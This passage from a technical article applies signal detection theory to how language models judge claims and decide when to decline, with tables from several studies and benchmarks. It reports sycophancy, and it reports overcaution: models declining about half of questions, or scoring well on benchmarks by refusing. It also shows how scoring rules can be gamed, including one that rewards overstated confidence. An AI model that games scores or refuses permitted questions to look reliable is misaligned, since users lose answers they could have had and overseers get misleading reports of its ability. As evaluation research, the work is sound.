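| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Approximate accuracy | d′, wrong place 150–300 m away | d′, wrong place 3–6 km away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.5% | 35.1% | 68% | 0.68 | 2.36 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 13.1% | 83% | 0.32 | 1.95 |
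| Qwen3-VL 8B | 44.4% | 18.8% | 77% | 0.51 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 70.4% | 43.8% | 58% | 0.24 | 1.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 61.1% | 43% | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Always "no" | 0% | 0% | 90% | 0 | 0 |

Always answering "no" is more accurate than any of the five models. Gemini has the highest d′ at every distance but ranks third among the models on accuracy, behind two with a much stronger bias towards "no". At the shortest distance, which matters most to a delivery company, no model reaches a d′ of 1.

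Opus's c rises from +0.23 for the nearest wrong places to +1.04 for the farthest because distant places are easier to reject, which shifts the distribution of false claims, and therefore the midpoint, to the left. The rise does not mean that Opus applied a stricter threshold to distant places, since the true claims, and so the hit rate, are the same in both calculations. Comparing c between models is therefore fair only if they judged the same items.

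The models' confidence ratings would have made a poor graded scale in some cases. Qwen3-VL 8B gave a confidence of at least 0.8 for every false claim it accepted, while Opus did so for 9.8% of the false claims it accepted.

### Are models credulous or skeptical?

Psychologists who study lying use the term truth-bias for the tendency to believe that others are honest. Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn’t Enough*, measured it in eight models as the share of all messages judged truthful. Each model judged 200 hotel reviews, half genuine and half deceptive, under three prompts, for 4,800 judgements in all. When honest and dishonest messages are equal in number, a share above 50% indicates credulity.

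Truth-bias averaged 71.00% across the prompts for three models without reasoning training and 59.33% for three reasoning models from the same companies. The table shows results for all eight models under a neutral prompt to judge whether the writer was lying or telling the truth. d′ and c are calculated from the first two columns, after the usual correction.

| | Genuine reviews judged truthful | Deceptive reviews judged deceptive | Accuracy | d′ | c |
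|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 86% | 53% | 69.5% | 1.14 | −0.50 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 75% | 59% | 67.0% | 0.89 | −0.22 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92% | 33% | 62.5% | 0.94 | −0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58% | 52% | 55.0% | 0.25 | −0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 10% | 54.5% | 0.91 | −1.72 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 44% | 54.0% | 0.21 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 95% | 10% | 52.5% | 0.34 | −1.43 |
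| o4-mini (reasoning) | 96% | 7% | 51.5% | 0.26 | −1.57 |

All eight models leaned towards "truthful", some barely and others so strongly that they caught almost no deceptive reviews. Judged by accuracy, GPT-4.1 looks little better than guessing and is 12.5 points behind o3, but the two models have about the same d′. Much of the accuracy gap may therefore come from GPT-4.1's very low threshold for answering "truthful". The comparison is imprecise because GPT-4.1's hit rate is close to the ceiling and the 95% interval for its d′ runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.6.

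Reasoning training did not always reduce credulity. R1 was more truth-biased than V3, its counterpart without such training, under all three prompts. A small change in wording could also matter more than the type of model. When the prompt mentioned that the text might be deceptive, Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 39% of genuine reviews, down from 86%. Its c rose to +0.55, a shift from credulity to skepticism, and its d′ fell by half. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged only 21.5% of reviews truthful when told that half were deceptive.

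Barkett and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are still more truth-biased than people, but their figures are mixed. Under the neutral prompt, the three paired reasoning models judged an average of about 72% of messages truthful, compared with 63.86% for people in an earlier study. When told the proportions, the models averaged about 57% and people 59.33%. The earlier study also used different kinds of messages, so any comparison with people is rough.

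Hotel reviews test whether a model can spot a lie about someone's private experience, which it cannot look up in memory. A model that labels false reviews as true may still reject a false claim about geography. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current ones.

Newer studies have found both skeptical and credulous leanings. On the geolocation test, Opus 5 and Qwen3-VL 8B were skeptical at both the shortest and the longest distance, while Gemini 3.6 Flash and Haiku 4.5 were credulous. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, asked 16 open models to sort simple statements into true, false and neither. The models tended to overuse one label, and for Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct that label was "false".

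In fact-checking, a model's threshold can depend on who is speaking. *Unequal Verdicts* (2026) gave six models the same statements with a neutral, male or female version of the speaker's job title. Llama 3.2 3B changed its verdict about 23% of the time, in no clear direction. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B labelled statements "false" more often when the speaker was male, but the effects were small (0.11 to 0.17 standard deviations). A single c for the whole test would hide such differences, as it hides myside bias in people.

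### Credulity and sycophancy

Barkett and colleagues also report sycophantic tendencies in GPT-4.1, o4-mini and R1, based on the models' lopsided accuracy. Averaged over the prompts, for example, GPT-4.1 correctly classified 98% of the genuine reviews and 16% of the deceptive ones. A low threshold for judging statements true is enough to produce this pattern. The user in these experiments expressed no opinion for the model to agree with, so the results cannot distinguish sycophancy from credulity.

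A direct test of sycophancy has to vary what the user thinks. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) did this by asking each question in three versions: without a hint, with the user suggesting an answer, and with a Stanford professor suggesting it. In true-or-false tests, the tester can calculate c once for claims the user endorses and once for claims the user doubts, then use the difference as a measure of sycophancy.

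The user's suggestions should be right as often as they are wrong, just as a political test needs both true and false claims that favour each side. Otherwise, if the user is usually wrong, a sycophantic model will look less discerning than it is, and if the user is usually right, it will look more discerning than it is.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction between default credulity and agreement with a user. In its experiments, giving in to pressure lowered accuracy by 6.3 percentage points on average. Reasoning models shifted towards the user's view under pressure about as much as other models did, so a model with lower truth-bias on hotel reviews may still be sycophantic.

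### What moves the threshold

Cacioli tested whether temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, shifts the model's threshold. Three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered factual questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0. Cacioli then measured how well the average log-probability of the words in a model's answer separated right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli had registered six predictions before collecting the data.

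| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Temperature changes c but not the AUC | Failed: both rose |
| Discernment falls at temperatures above 1 | Failed: it rose in five of six conditions |
| Evidence is more spread out for right answers than for wrong ones | Supported in all 42 conditions |
| Discernment differs between subjects | Supported: science and technology was the hardest subject |
| A multiple-choice test gives matching estimates of discernment | Not supported: two models scored close to the ceiling |
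| Models with similar calibration error differ in discernment or threshold | The planned test was not possible, but a fallback analysis pointed this way |

The AUC rose by 0.07 to 0.15 from the lowest temperature to the highest, far more than Cacioli's limit of 0.016 for "no change". The models had not become more knowledgeable. Llama 3 8B, before instruction training, got 59.2% of one set of questions right at the lowest temperature and 33.6% at the highest. Raising the temperature changed the answers and also spread out their probabilities, which separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly.

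Temperature has a simpler effect when the answer is a single word, "True" or "False". It divides the log-odds of "True" against "False" by the same number for every claim, so the claims keep their order and each stays on the same side of 0. The AUC and the verdicts are therefore the same at any temperature if the tester reads the probabilities directly. If the tester instead samples the answer from those probabilities, a higher temperature brings every verdict closer to a coin toss. This lowers d′, so it acts as noise rather than skepticism.

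Cacioli's results also show that probabilities can be misleading evidence. The models often gave their own wrong answers a higher probability than the correct answers, because their own answers used the wording they were most likely to produce. But they separated correct answers well from wrong answers picked at random (a d_a of 1.7 to 3.4). Comparing "True" with "False" largely avoids this wording problem, since the same two words are compared for every claim.

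Changing the prompt is more likely to move the threshold. In a task that involved spotting AI-written text, Laubrock varied the order of the answer options and added a sentence stating what share of the texts came from an AI. The results may not carry over to judging factual claims.

| Change to the prompt | Average change in c | Average change in d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Stated share of AI texts raised from 20% to 80% | 1.19 | 0.14 |
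| Answer options in the opposite order | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Sentence about the share added | 0.42 | 0.13 |

The figures omit the direction of each change. Raising the stated share moved c in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards "AI". In the other 24, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text at either share, so c could not move. d′ rose in some comparisons and fell in others, and the interval for the change excluded 0 in 28 of the 72.

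Option order alone could decide the result. The base version of OLMo 2 called 89% of short chat messages AI-written with the options in one order and 0% in the other. Laubrock concludes that c is a property of the model and prompt together. A published c therefore needs to be reported with the exact prompt, and a tester who uses only one order may be measuring a preference for the first or last option.

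Instructions to be cautious can also have effects beyond moving the threshold. Cacioli's cautious system prompt hardly changed c, but it made two models refuse 8% to 11% of questions and slightly lowered their discernment. Gupta and Tanwisuth found a much cleaner shift in bias when they varied system prompts for safety decisions. Testers therefore have to measure the effect of each prompt they use.

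### Claims that are neither true nor false for the model

All of these measures assume that every claim is true or false and that the model's evidence falls on a single scale from false to true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that a model can also lack support for either verdict. In their scheme, a claim is true for a model if what it learned in training sufficiently supports the claim, false if it sufficiently supports the claim's negation, and neither otherwise.

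They created claims of the third kind by inventing names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They mixed these with true and false claims about cities, medicines and word meanings, half of them negated, and tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

They then trained classifiers, known as probes, on the models' internal activations. Probes with only two categories, "true" and "false", often confidently placed the invented claims in one of them, even though the researchers had given these probes a way to signal uncertainty. The researchers' own method trains three probes, one each for true, false and neither, on all the words of a statement and combines their results. It classified the statements better, and also worked better on subjects it had not been trained on.

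The probes for "true" and "false" did not point in exactly opposite directions, as they would if truth and falsehood were two ends of one line. A low reading for truth is therefore not the same as a high reading for falsehood, and a single evidence score can confuse evidence against a claim with a lack of evidence. d′ is still useful when a model must answer "true" or "false", but it describes only those answers, not everything the model represents.

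The third signal might partly reflect the strangeness of the invented names. A model could detect that "Staakess" is an odd string of letters without having a general ability to detect gaps in its knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented names only stand in for missing knowledge and need further validation.

It is safest to score such claims separately from the false ones. If a tester adds 100 invented claims to 100 false ones and counts "false" as the right answer to all of them, a skeptical model gains points for rejecting names it has never seen. When the invented claims are reported separately, the share the model calls true shows its bias when it has no facts to go on. This bias can differ from its c on familiar claims.

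Even then, "false" is a defensible answer to a claim that places a non-existent city in a non-existent country. The tester should explain in the instructions how to treat such cases and preferably offer "neither" as an option. With three labels, the tester can report the full table of labels against answers and an AUC for each pair of labels.

A claim may concern something real but too obscure for the model to have learned about. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training has no grounds for saying so. A test of truthfulness should still mark "false" as correct, because the user cares whether the claim is true. A test of honesty, such as the one by Ren and colleagues, has to compare the answer with what the model believes.

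### How skeptical a judge should be

A c of 0 means the model favors neither answer, but the best threshold depends on how common false claims are and how much harm each kind of error does.

Suppose a judge has some evidence about a claim. If the judge answers "true", the expected cost is the probability that the claim is false times the cost of accepting a falsehood. If the judge answers "false", it is the probability that the claim is true times the cost of rejecting a truth. Answering "true" is better when:

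P(true) ÷ P(false) > cost of accepting a falsehood ÷ cost of rejecting a truth

The left side depends on two things. One is how common true and false claims were to begin with. The other is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often evidence of this strength comes with a true claim than with a false one. By Bayes' rule, P(true) ÷ P(false) equals the likelihood ratio times (share true ÷ share false). Moving the shares to the other side gives the rule: call a claim true when

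likelihood ratio > (share false ÷ share true) × (cost of accepting a falsehood ÷ cost of rejecting a truth)

If both heaps of evidence are bell-shaped and equally wide, the likelihood ratio is 1 at the midpoint between them and rises steadily to the right. At a distance x from the midpoint, its natural logarithm is d′ × x. The best threshold is therefore:

best c = ln(right side of the rule) ÷ d′

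The table applies this to a judge with a d′ of 2.

| Share of claims that are false | Cost of accepting a falsehood, relative to rejecting a truth | Best c | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Equal | −1.1 | 98% | 54% |
| 10% | 9 times as high | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 50% | Equal | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 50% | 9 times as high | +1.1 | 46% | 2% |

In the first row, the right side of the rule is 1/9, its logarithm is −2.2, and dividing by 2 gives −1.1. Although this judge accepts more than half of all false claims, it makes only about 70 errors among 1,000 claims, rejecting 16 true ones and accepting 54 false ones. A judge with the same discernment and a c of 0 makes about 159 errors, including 143 true claims that it rejects.

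If accepting a falsehood does nine times as much harm as rejecting a truth, the ranking reverses. With each rejected truth counted as 1 and each accepted falsehood as 9, the lenient judge's errors total about 501 and the neutral judge's about 286.

When most claims are true, a judge with less discernment should lean further toward accepting them. If d′ is 1, a tenth of claims are false and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best c is −2.2, and the judge accepts nearly everything. Its evidence is seldom strong enough to outweigh the fact that most claims are true. Two models with different d′ can therefore differ in c even if both have the right threshold for the same job.

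The rule also shows how a judge should respond to new information about the shares. When the share of AI texts in Laubrock's experiment rose from 20% to 80%, an ideal judge's log-odds would have shifted by ln 16, or 2.77. The base models shifted by 6% to 51% as much. After post-training, five of the six models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times as much as the ideal judge. The shift also depended on wording. For the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, it fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the human share came first in the sentence.

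So telling a model how common false claims are is an unreliable way to set its threshold. If the model gives graded responses, the tester can set the threshold afterwards by trying different cut-offs on a separate set of labelled claims and keeping the one whose errors do the least total harm. If the share of false claims in that set differs from the share in the intended use, the tester has to weight the errors to match the intended use. Unlike the formula for the best c, this method works even if the two heaps differ in width.

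Whether a leaning towards one answer is an error depends on how common deception is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Half of the hotel reviews were deceptive, so if both mistakes did equal harm, the best c was 0, and GPT-4.1's c of −1.72 meant it accepted reviews as genuine far too readily. With the same d′ of 0.91, that threshold would be about right for a website where 17% of reviews were deceptive and both mistakes did equal harm. If accepting a deceptive review did nine times as much harm as rejecting a genuine one, it would be right only where about 2% were deceptive.

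## Scoring answers when the model may decline

When a model can decline open questions, its score depends on its knowledge, its discernment, and its readiness to answer. A tester can measure knowledge as the share of questions the model gets right when it has to answer every one. Discernment here is how well the model can tell its own right answers from its wrong ones, rather than how well it judges someone else's claims. Readiness works like the threshold for calling a claim true, and is reflected in the answer rate.

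A single score mixes all of these because it has to give declining a value. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, point out that a refusal counts as a wrong answer when measuring accuracy, but as a right one when measuring the share of questions answered wrongly. In the net score, it counts as halfway between the two. Whichever value the tester picks, a model can change its score by declining more or less often. Even refusing at random lowers the share of questions answered wrongly.

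### The penalty rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model can expect this many points from giving it:

p − (1 − p) × L

This is more than 0 only if p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). A tester who wants answering to pay only above a chosen probability t therefore sets the penalty at:

L = t ÷ (1 − t)

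| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected points for an answer that is 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −1.0 |

With a penalty of 0 for wrong answers, the score is plain accuracy, and with a penalty of 1 it is the net score that AA-Omniscience uses. The right penalty depends on how much harm errors do. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that misstating an elevator's capacity limit is worse than making up what an acronym stands for.

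The same article describes an equivalent scheme without negative marks, in which a right answer scores 1, declining scores t and a wrong answer scores 0. Subtracting t from this score and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty score, so both schemes rank models identically. With t at 75%, though, a model that declines every question gets 75% of the maximum score under this scheme and 0 under the penalty scheme.

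### One penalty ranks P first, another ranks Q first

Two hypothetical models, P and Q, take a 100-question test. P gets 60 right, gets 20 wrong, and declines 20. Q gets 40 right, gets 2 wrong, and declines 58.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 40 | 38 |
| 3 | 0 | 34 |
| 9 | −120 | 22 |

P scores higher when the penalty is below about 1.1, which corresponds to a threshold of 53%. Above that, Q leads by a rapidly growing margin. A user can choose between the models as they stand from these scores, if the penalty matches the harm a wrong answer does in that use. The scores don't show which model is better at recognizing its own errors, because Q may have made only two mistakes either by choosing well which questions to answer or by answering so few.

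### Confidence targets

P was not told that a wrong answer would lose 9 points. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues propose adding to each question an instruction to answer only if the model is more than, say, 75% confident, along with the matching penalty for a wrong answer. (The preprint gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Several human exams have worked this way, including earlier versions of the American SAT and India's entrance exam for engineering colleges.

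Stating the target also settles a dispute about fairness. No penalty suits every use, so developers could object to any hidden one, and a model tuned for one hidden penalty would score worse under another. If the question states the penalty, a single model can in principle do best at every target by adjusting how often it answers. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. The model doesn't have to state probabilities, only to answer when it is sure enough for the target.

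A tester can check whether a model declines when it should by asking the same questions at several confidence targets. At a target of 75%, at least 75% of the answers given should be right. A model that declines nearly everything might pass that check, so the tester also has to look at the answers it adds as the target falls. Those added when the target drops from 90% to 75% should be right between 75% and 90% of the time. With no penalty for wrong answers, the model should answer every question.

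In the 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues tested stated scoring rules on four models with the SimpleQA questions. They also tested a precaution in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers are inconsistent. When the question did not mention scoring, the precaution lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated how it would be scored, the precaution helped at every penalty. With no penalty, the model used its second attempt to choose the better answer instead of declining, and GPT-5's accuracy rose from 50% to 51%. With a penalty of 1, its score per question rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

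Without the precaution, stating a penalty of 1 instead of hiding it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With one exception, the models declined more often as the threshold rose, but still not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below 0 without the precaution, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence target. A test with stated targets measures whether a model can adjust its threshold for answering, while a test without them measures its default threshold. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, so a tester who cares about everyday use needs both.

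### The Distributional Correctness Score

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects that a penalty looks only at the answer a model gives and ignores how it spreads its belief over the alternatives. Burns compares two models on a multiple-choice question that includes "I don't know" as an option:

| | Probability of the right answer | Of all wrong answers | Of "I don't know" | Distributional Correctness Score |
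|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 59% | 1% | −0.19 |
| Model 2 | 40% | 21% | 39% | +0.12 |

Both models favour the right answer, so both get full marks if the tester counts only the most probable option. But Model 1's doubt goes to wrong answers and Model 2's mostly to "I don't know". The Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) separates them:

DCS = (probability of right answer − probability of wrong answers) × (1 − probability of "I don't know")

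The score runs from −1 to +1, and a model that puts all its probability on "I don't know" gets 0. Multiplying the probability of wrong answers by t ÷ (1 − t) sets the same threshold as the penalty rule.

An ordinary penalty also separates the two models if the tester samples many answers instead of taking the most probable one, which weakens the objection. With a penalty of 1, Model 1 would average 0.40 − 0.59, or −0.19, and Model 2 would average +0.19. DCS therefore adds only its final factor, which can favour the less careful model. Suppose one model puts 20% on the right answer and 80% on "I don't know", while another puts 60% on the right answer and 40% on wrong ones. Both average 0.20 with a penalty of 1, but DCS gives 0.04 to the first model, which is never wrong, and 0.20 to the second.

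DCS also encourages a model to overstate its confidence. If a model is 60% sure of an answer and puts the remaining 40% on "I don't know", its expected score is 0.07. If it puts 100% on the answer instead, its expected score rises to 0.20. Burns chose this deliberately and says that DCS is not a proper scoring rule (one under which honest probabilities earn the most on average). Burns wanted to reward abstaining over confident error, and DCS does this when two models are equally likely to give the right answer.

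Burns tested six small open models on 12 existing multiple-choice benchmarks. On half of the benchmarks, every model scored below 0. The highest score was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad exam on which its accuracy was 68%. All six models averaged below 0 across the 12 benchmarks, so a model that always declined would have ranked first.

A few results looked contradictory. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, had 0% accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, but a DCS slightly above 0. Burns attributes this to a failure to follow the format. The two scores together suggest that "I don't know" was the most probable option on most or all of the questions, and that the right answer was slightly more probable than the wrong one. If so, the model had some knowledge, but its threshold for answering was too high to show it. Reporting the answer rate next to the score would have made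 this clear.

### Comparing models at the same answer rate

To find out whether Q chose its answers better than P, a tester can make P as cautious as Q. This requires a confidence rating for each of P's answers. The tester can also tell P to guess on the 20 questions it declined. Suppose the results are:

| P's answers, from most to least confident | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The first 42 | 41 | 1 |
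| The next 38 | 19 | 19 |
| The 20 it had declined | 4 | 16 |

Q answered 42 questions and got two wrong. If P had answered only the 42 it was most confident about, it would have got one wrong and scored 41, 40, 38 and 32 at the four penalties, ahead of Q each time. Q's advantage at high penalties came from answering less often, and P could have had it too by raising its threshold. (In a real test this small, a difference of one answer could easily be chance.)

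A risk-coverage curve plots risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, against coverage, the answer rate. P's risk is 2.4% at 42% coverage, 25% at 80% and 36% at 100%. A lower curve is better, and the area under it summarizes risk across the whole range of coverage.

The height of the curve depends on knowledge as well as discernment. Suppose Q, when told to guess, gets 10 of its 58 declined questions right. Its total is then 50 right answers, against P's 64. When allowed to decline, Q gave 40 of its 50 right answers and 2 of its 50 wrong ones. At the same answer rate, P gives 41 of its 64 right answers and 1 of its 36 wrong ones. Treating these shares as hit rates and false alarm rates gives a d′ of about 2.6 for Q and 2.3 for P. On these figures, P makes fewer errors than Q at the same answer rate only because it has more right answers to give, and Q is slightly better at separating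 its right answers from its wrong ones.

The AUC measures that ability without fixing an answer rate, this time by comparing the confidence ratings of right and wrong answers. For P it is about 0.86, counting ties within each of the three groups as half. A full report on a model therefore needs its accuracy when it answers everything, the AUC of its confidence, and how often it answers by default.

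Zhang and colleagues used equal answer rates to examine models that had been through training in when to decline. They divided the effect on errors into two parts. Suppose a model starts by answering 100 questions and gets 50 wrong. After training, it declines 40 questions, of which it used to get 32 wrong. On the other 60, it corrects eight old errors and makes two new ones. That leaves 50 − 32 − 6, or 12 errors in 60 answers, a risk of 20%. In general:

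risk = r ÷ c − A − D × (1 − c) ÷ c

r is the share of questions the model got wrong before training, and c is its answer rate afterwards. A is the net number of corrections per answer given (6 ÷ 60 in the example), and D is the share of declined questions that the model got wrong before training (32 ÷ 40). When two methods start from the same model and answer equally often, any difference in risk must come from A or D.

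One study compared TruthRL, a training method that uses a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, with the same starting model without that training. An outside filter withheld the starting model's least confident answers until the answer rates matched. The study tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. On average, the starting model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL's models declined. The figure was 59.5% for a filter based on the average log-probability of the answer, and 84.6% for one based on semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning.

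TruthRL's models were no better than a good outside filter at choosing which questions to decline. They still made fewer errors, because training had also improved their answers, by about five net corrections per 100 answers given. Anyone comparing only hallucination rates would have attributed the whole improvement to better abstention.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the models only to answer correctly and used a filter to decide when to decline. The filter in the table's last column is a probe trained to predict whether an answer is right. The table shows the average risk at answer rates that match within each row but differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

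| Method that trains the model to decline | Its own risk | Starting model with a semantic entropy filter | Model trained for accuracy, with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

Two of the three methods did worse than filtering the answers of the untrained model. The probe approach has only a small lead over TruthRL. Across three versions of TruthRL, it had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its average lead came entirely from one model, Qwen3 8B. Nobody has yet shown that the result holds for much larger models.

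The experiments also confirm that a better risk-coverage curve does not prove better discernment. Training for accuracy raised the share of right answers in every case, by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points. It often made the models' confidence ratings worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUC, particularly for Llama 3.1 8B. The area under the risk-coverage curve still improved in 28 of 36 cases because the models made fewer errors.

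When a model declines a question, there is no answer to rate. A filter can therefore make the model answer less often than it already does, but not more often. To trace the rest of the curve, the tester has to get the model to guess, and the model may not fully comply.

### The random-refusal test

Published results rarely include confidence ratings, but a reader can still check whether a cautious model dropped mainly wrong answers or dropped right and wrong ones alike. The check asks how many right answers would be left if the less cautious model had refused at random until it answered equally few questions:

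right answers expected = right answers before × (new answer rate ÷ old answer rate)

If the cautious model has about that many right answers, its refusals show no discernment. If it has many more, it probably declined questions it would have got wrong.

When OpenAI announced the 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues, it compared two of its models on SimpleQA. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined about half of the questions, while the older o4-mini declined almost none.

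| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| o4-mini with random refusals (calculated) | 12% | 36% | 52% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The cautious model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% of the questions correctly, while random refusal would have left o4-mini with 12%. Its share of correct answers was two percentage points lower than o4-mini's, and its share of wrong answers was 49 points lower. But gpt-5-thinking-mini might simply know more than o4-mini. If it could have answered 46% of the questions correctly, refusing at random would have produced the same figures.

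Data in the 2026 article by Kalai and colleagues can rule this out. They ran the newer model, which they call GPT-5-mini, once with no mention of scoring and once with an instruction to make its best guess. It declined to answer more often in this run than OpenAI's earlier figures show.

| GPT-5-mini | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| The same with random refusals (calculated) | 8.1% | 28.7% | 63.2% |
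| Free to decline | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

When told to guess, GPT-5-mini got only 21.8% right, so it had hardly more knowledge than o4-mini, which got 20.2% right under the same instruction. When free to decline, it withheld about a quarter of its right answers and nearly three quarters of its wrong ones, keeping twice as many right answers as it would have by declining at random. This corresponds to a hit rate of 73% and a false alarm rate of 27%, which give a d′ of about 1.2. GPT-5-mini therefore has moderate discernment and a good deal of caution. The calculation assumes that the instruction changed which questions the model answered but not the answers it gave.

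Accuracy alone would have misled a reader comparing o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, o4-mini was more accurate, by 20.6% to 16.0%, but GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate when both were told to guess.

Because models answer twice as a precaution, the same test can be applied to larger models, again comparing each model with itself. The figures below are calculated from the published scores at penalties of 0 and 1, which have only two decimals. The last column is therefore rough, especially for Claude Opus 4.5, which dropped few answers.

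| | Right and wrong before | Right and wrong after | Right after random refusals | Wrong answers as a share of all answers before | Wrong answers as a share of those dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 28% | 61%, 9% | 50% | 28% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 44% | 42%, 14% | 30% | 47% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 47% | 36%, 15% | 26% | 49% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 30% | 34%, 20% | 30% | 45% | 77% |

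Wrong answers were much more common among the dropped answers than among all answers, so inconsistency between two attempts is a useful sign of error for all four models. If the precaution had dropped answers at random, the last two columns would match.

A rise in the net score alone would not have established this, because random refusal raises the net score of any model that is wrong more often than right. For o4-mini, random refusal would have raised the score from −51 to −24.

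The test also works when a new model declines less than its predecessor. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search tools, and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower, so wrong answers must have increased slightly more than right ones. A lower threshold for answering could produce this pattern without any change in knowledge or discernment, since the questions a model used to decline tend to be the ones it is least sure about. A reader who saw only the accuracy would probably conclude that the model had learned more.

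### Partial credit for declining in KGHaluBench

Some benchmarks give credit for declining, so a model can score well largely by refusing to answer. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each question asks for a short description of a randomly chosen subject, such as a person, a business or a painting, including three particular facts. A response earns one point for each correct fact, but nothing if it differs too much from the subject's Wikipedia description. A refusal earns one point out of three. The main score, weighted accuracy, is the share of available points earned, adjusted for difficulty.

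The penalty rule favors declining when a model would get, on average, fewer than one of the three facts right. A model that always declined would score about 33%, higher than six of the 25 models did. But if a model does answer, a wrong fact lowers its score no more than a missing one, so the scoring still rewards guessing at details.

The published rates let us estimate how many points came from facts and how many from declining. The sum of the two estimates is within about one point of the published score.

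| | Declined | Described the wrong thing | Points from facts | Points from declining | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3% | 59% | 19 | 1 | 19.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3% | 53% | 22 | 1 | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 30% | 18 | 10 | 28.9% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 56% | 22% | 11 | 19 | 29.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.4% | 22% | 49 | 0 | 48.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 50% | 4% | 33 | 17 | 49.6% |
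| Always decline | 100% | 0% | 0 | 33 | about 33% |

GPT-oss-20b outranks Qwen 2.5 72B although it earned only half as many points from facts. About half of the responses it gave described the wrong thing, so it showed little skill in choosing when to answer. GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 mini have nearly equal scores, but they would suit different users because GPT-5 mini rarely describes the wrong thing, while GPT-4.1 mini supplies about one and a half times as many correct facts.

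Robertson and colleagues highlight Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Both described the right thing in 38.8% of their responses, which the researchers take to mean that the two know equally much. Llama declined far more often than Gemma and was wrong about half as often. If the two models do know equally much, Llama's refusals replaced only wrong answers, which is the best possible result on the random-refusal test. But Llama might have correctly described some of the things it declined to describe. If its refusals were random, it would have been right about 56% of the time had it answered everything, which would mean it knows more than Gemma. Asking Llama to attempt the questions it declined would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

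The researchers also warn that declining half of all questions, as GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 did, severely limits a model's usefulness. They recommend "constructive abstention", in which a model that declines also tells the user where to find reliable information. KGHaluBench gives such a response the same single point as a bare refusal.

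## Training for discernment and not just caution

Developers can turn any of these scores into a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model answers practice questions, a grader scores each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the score favours guessing or refusal, the model learns to guess or refuse.

### What each reward teaches

A right-or-wrong reward works like an accuracy score. Declining earns no more than an error, so the model learns to guess.

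A three-level reward gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and some amount a in between for declining. As with the penalty rule, answering pays only when the probability p of being right is high enough:

p > (1 + a) ÷ 2

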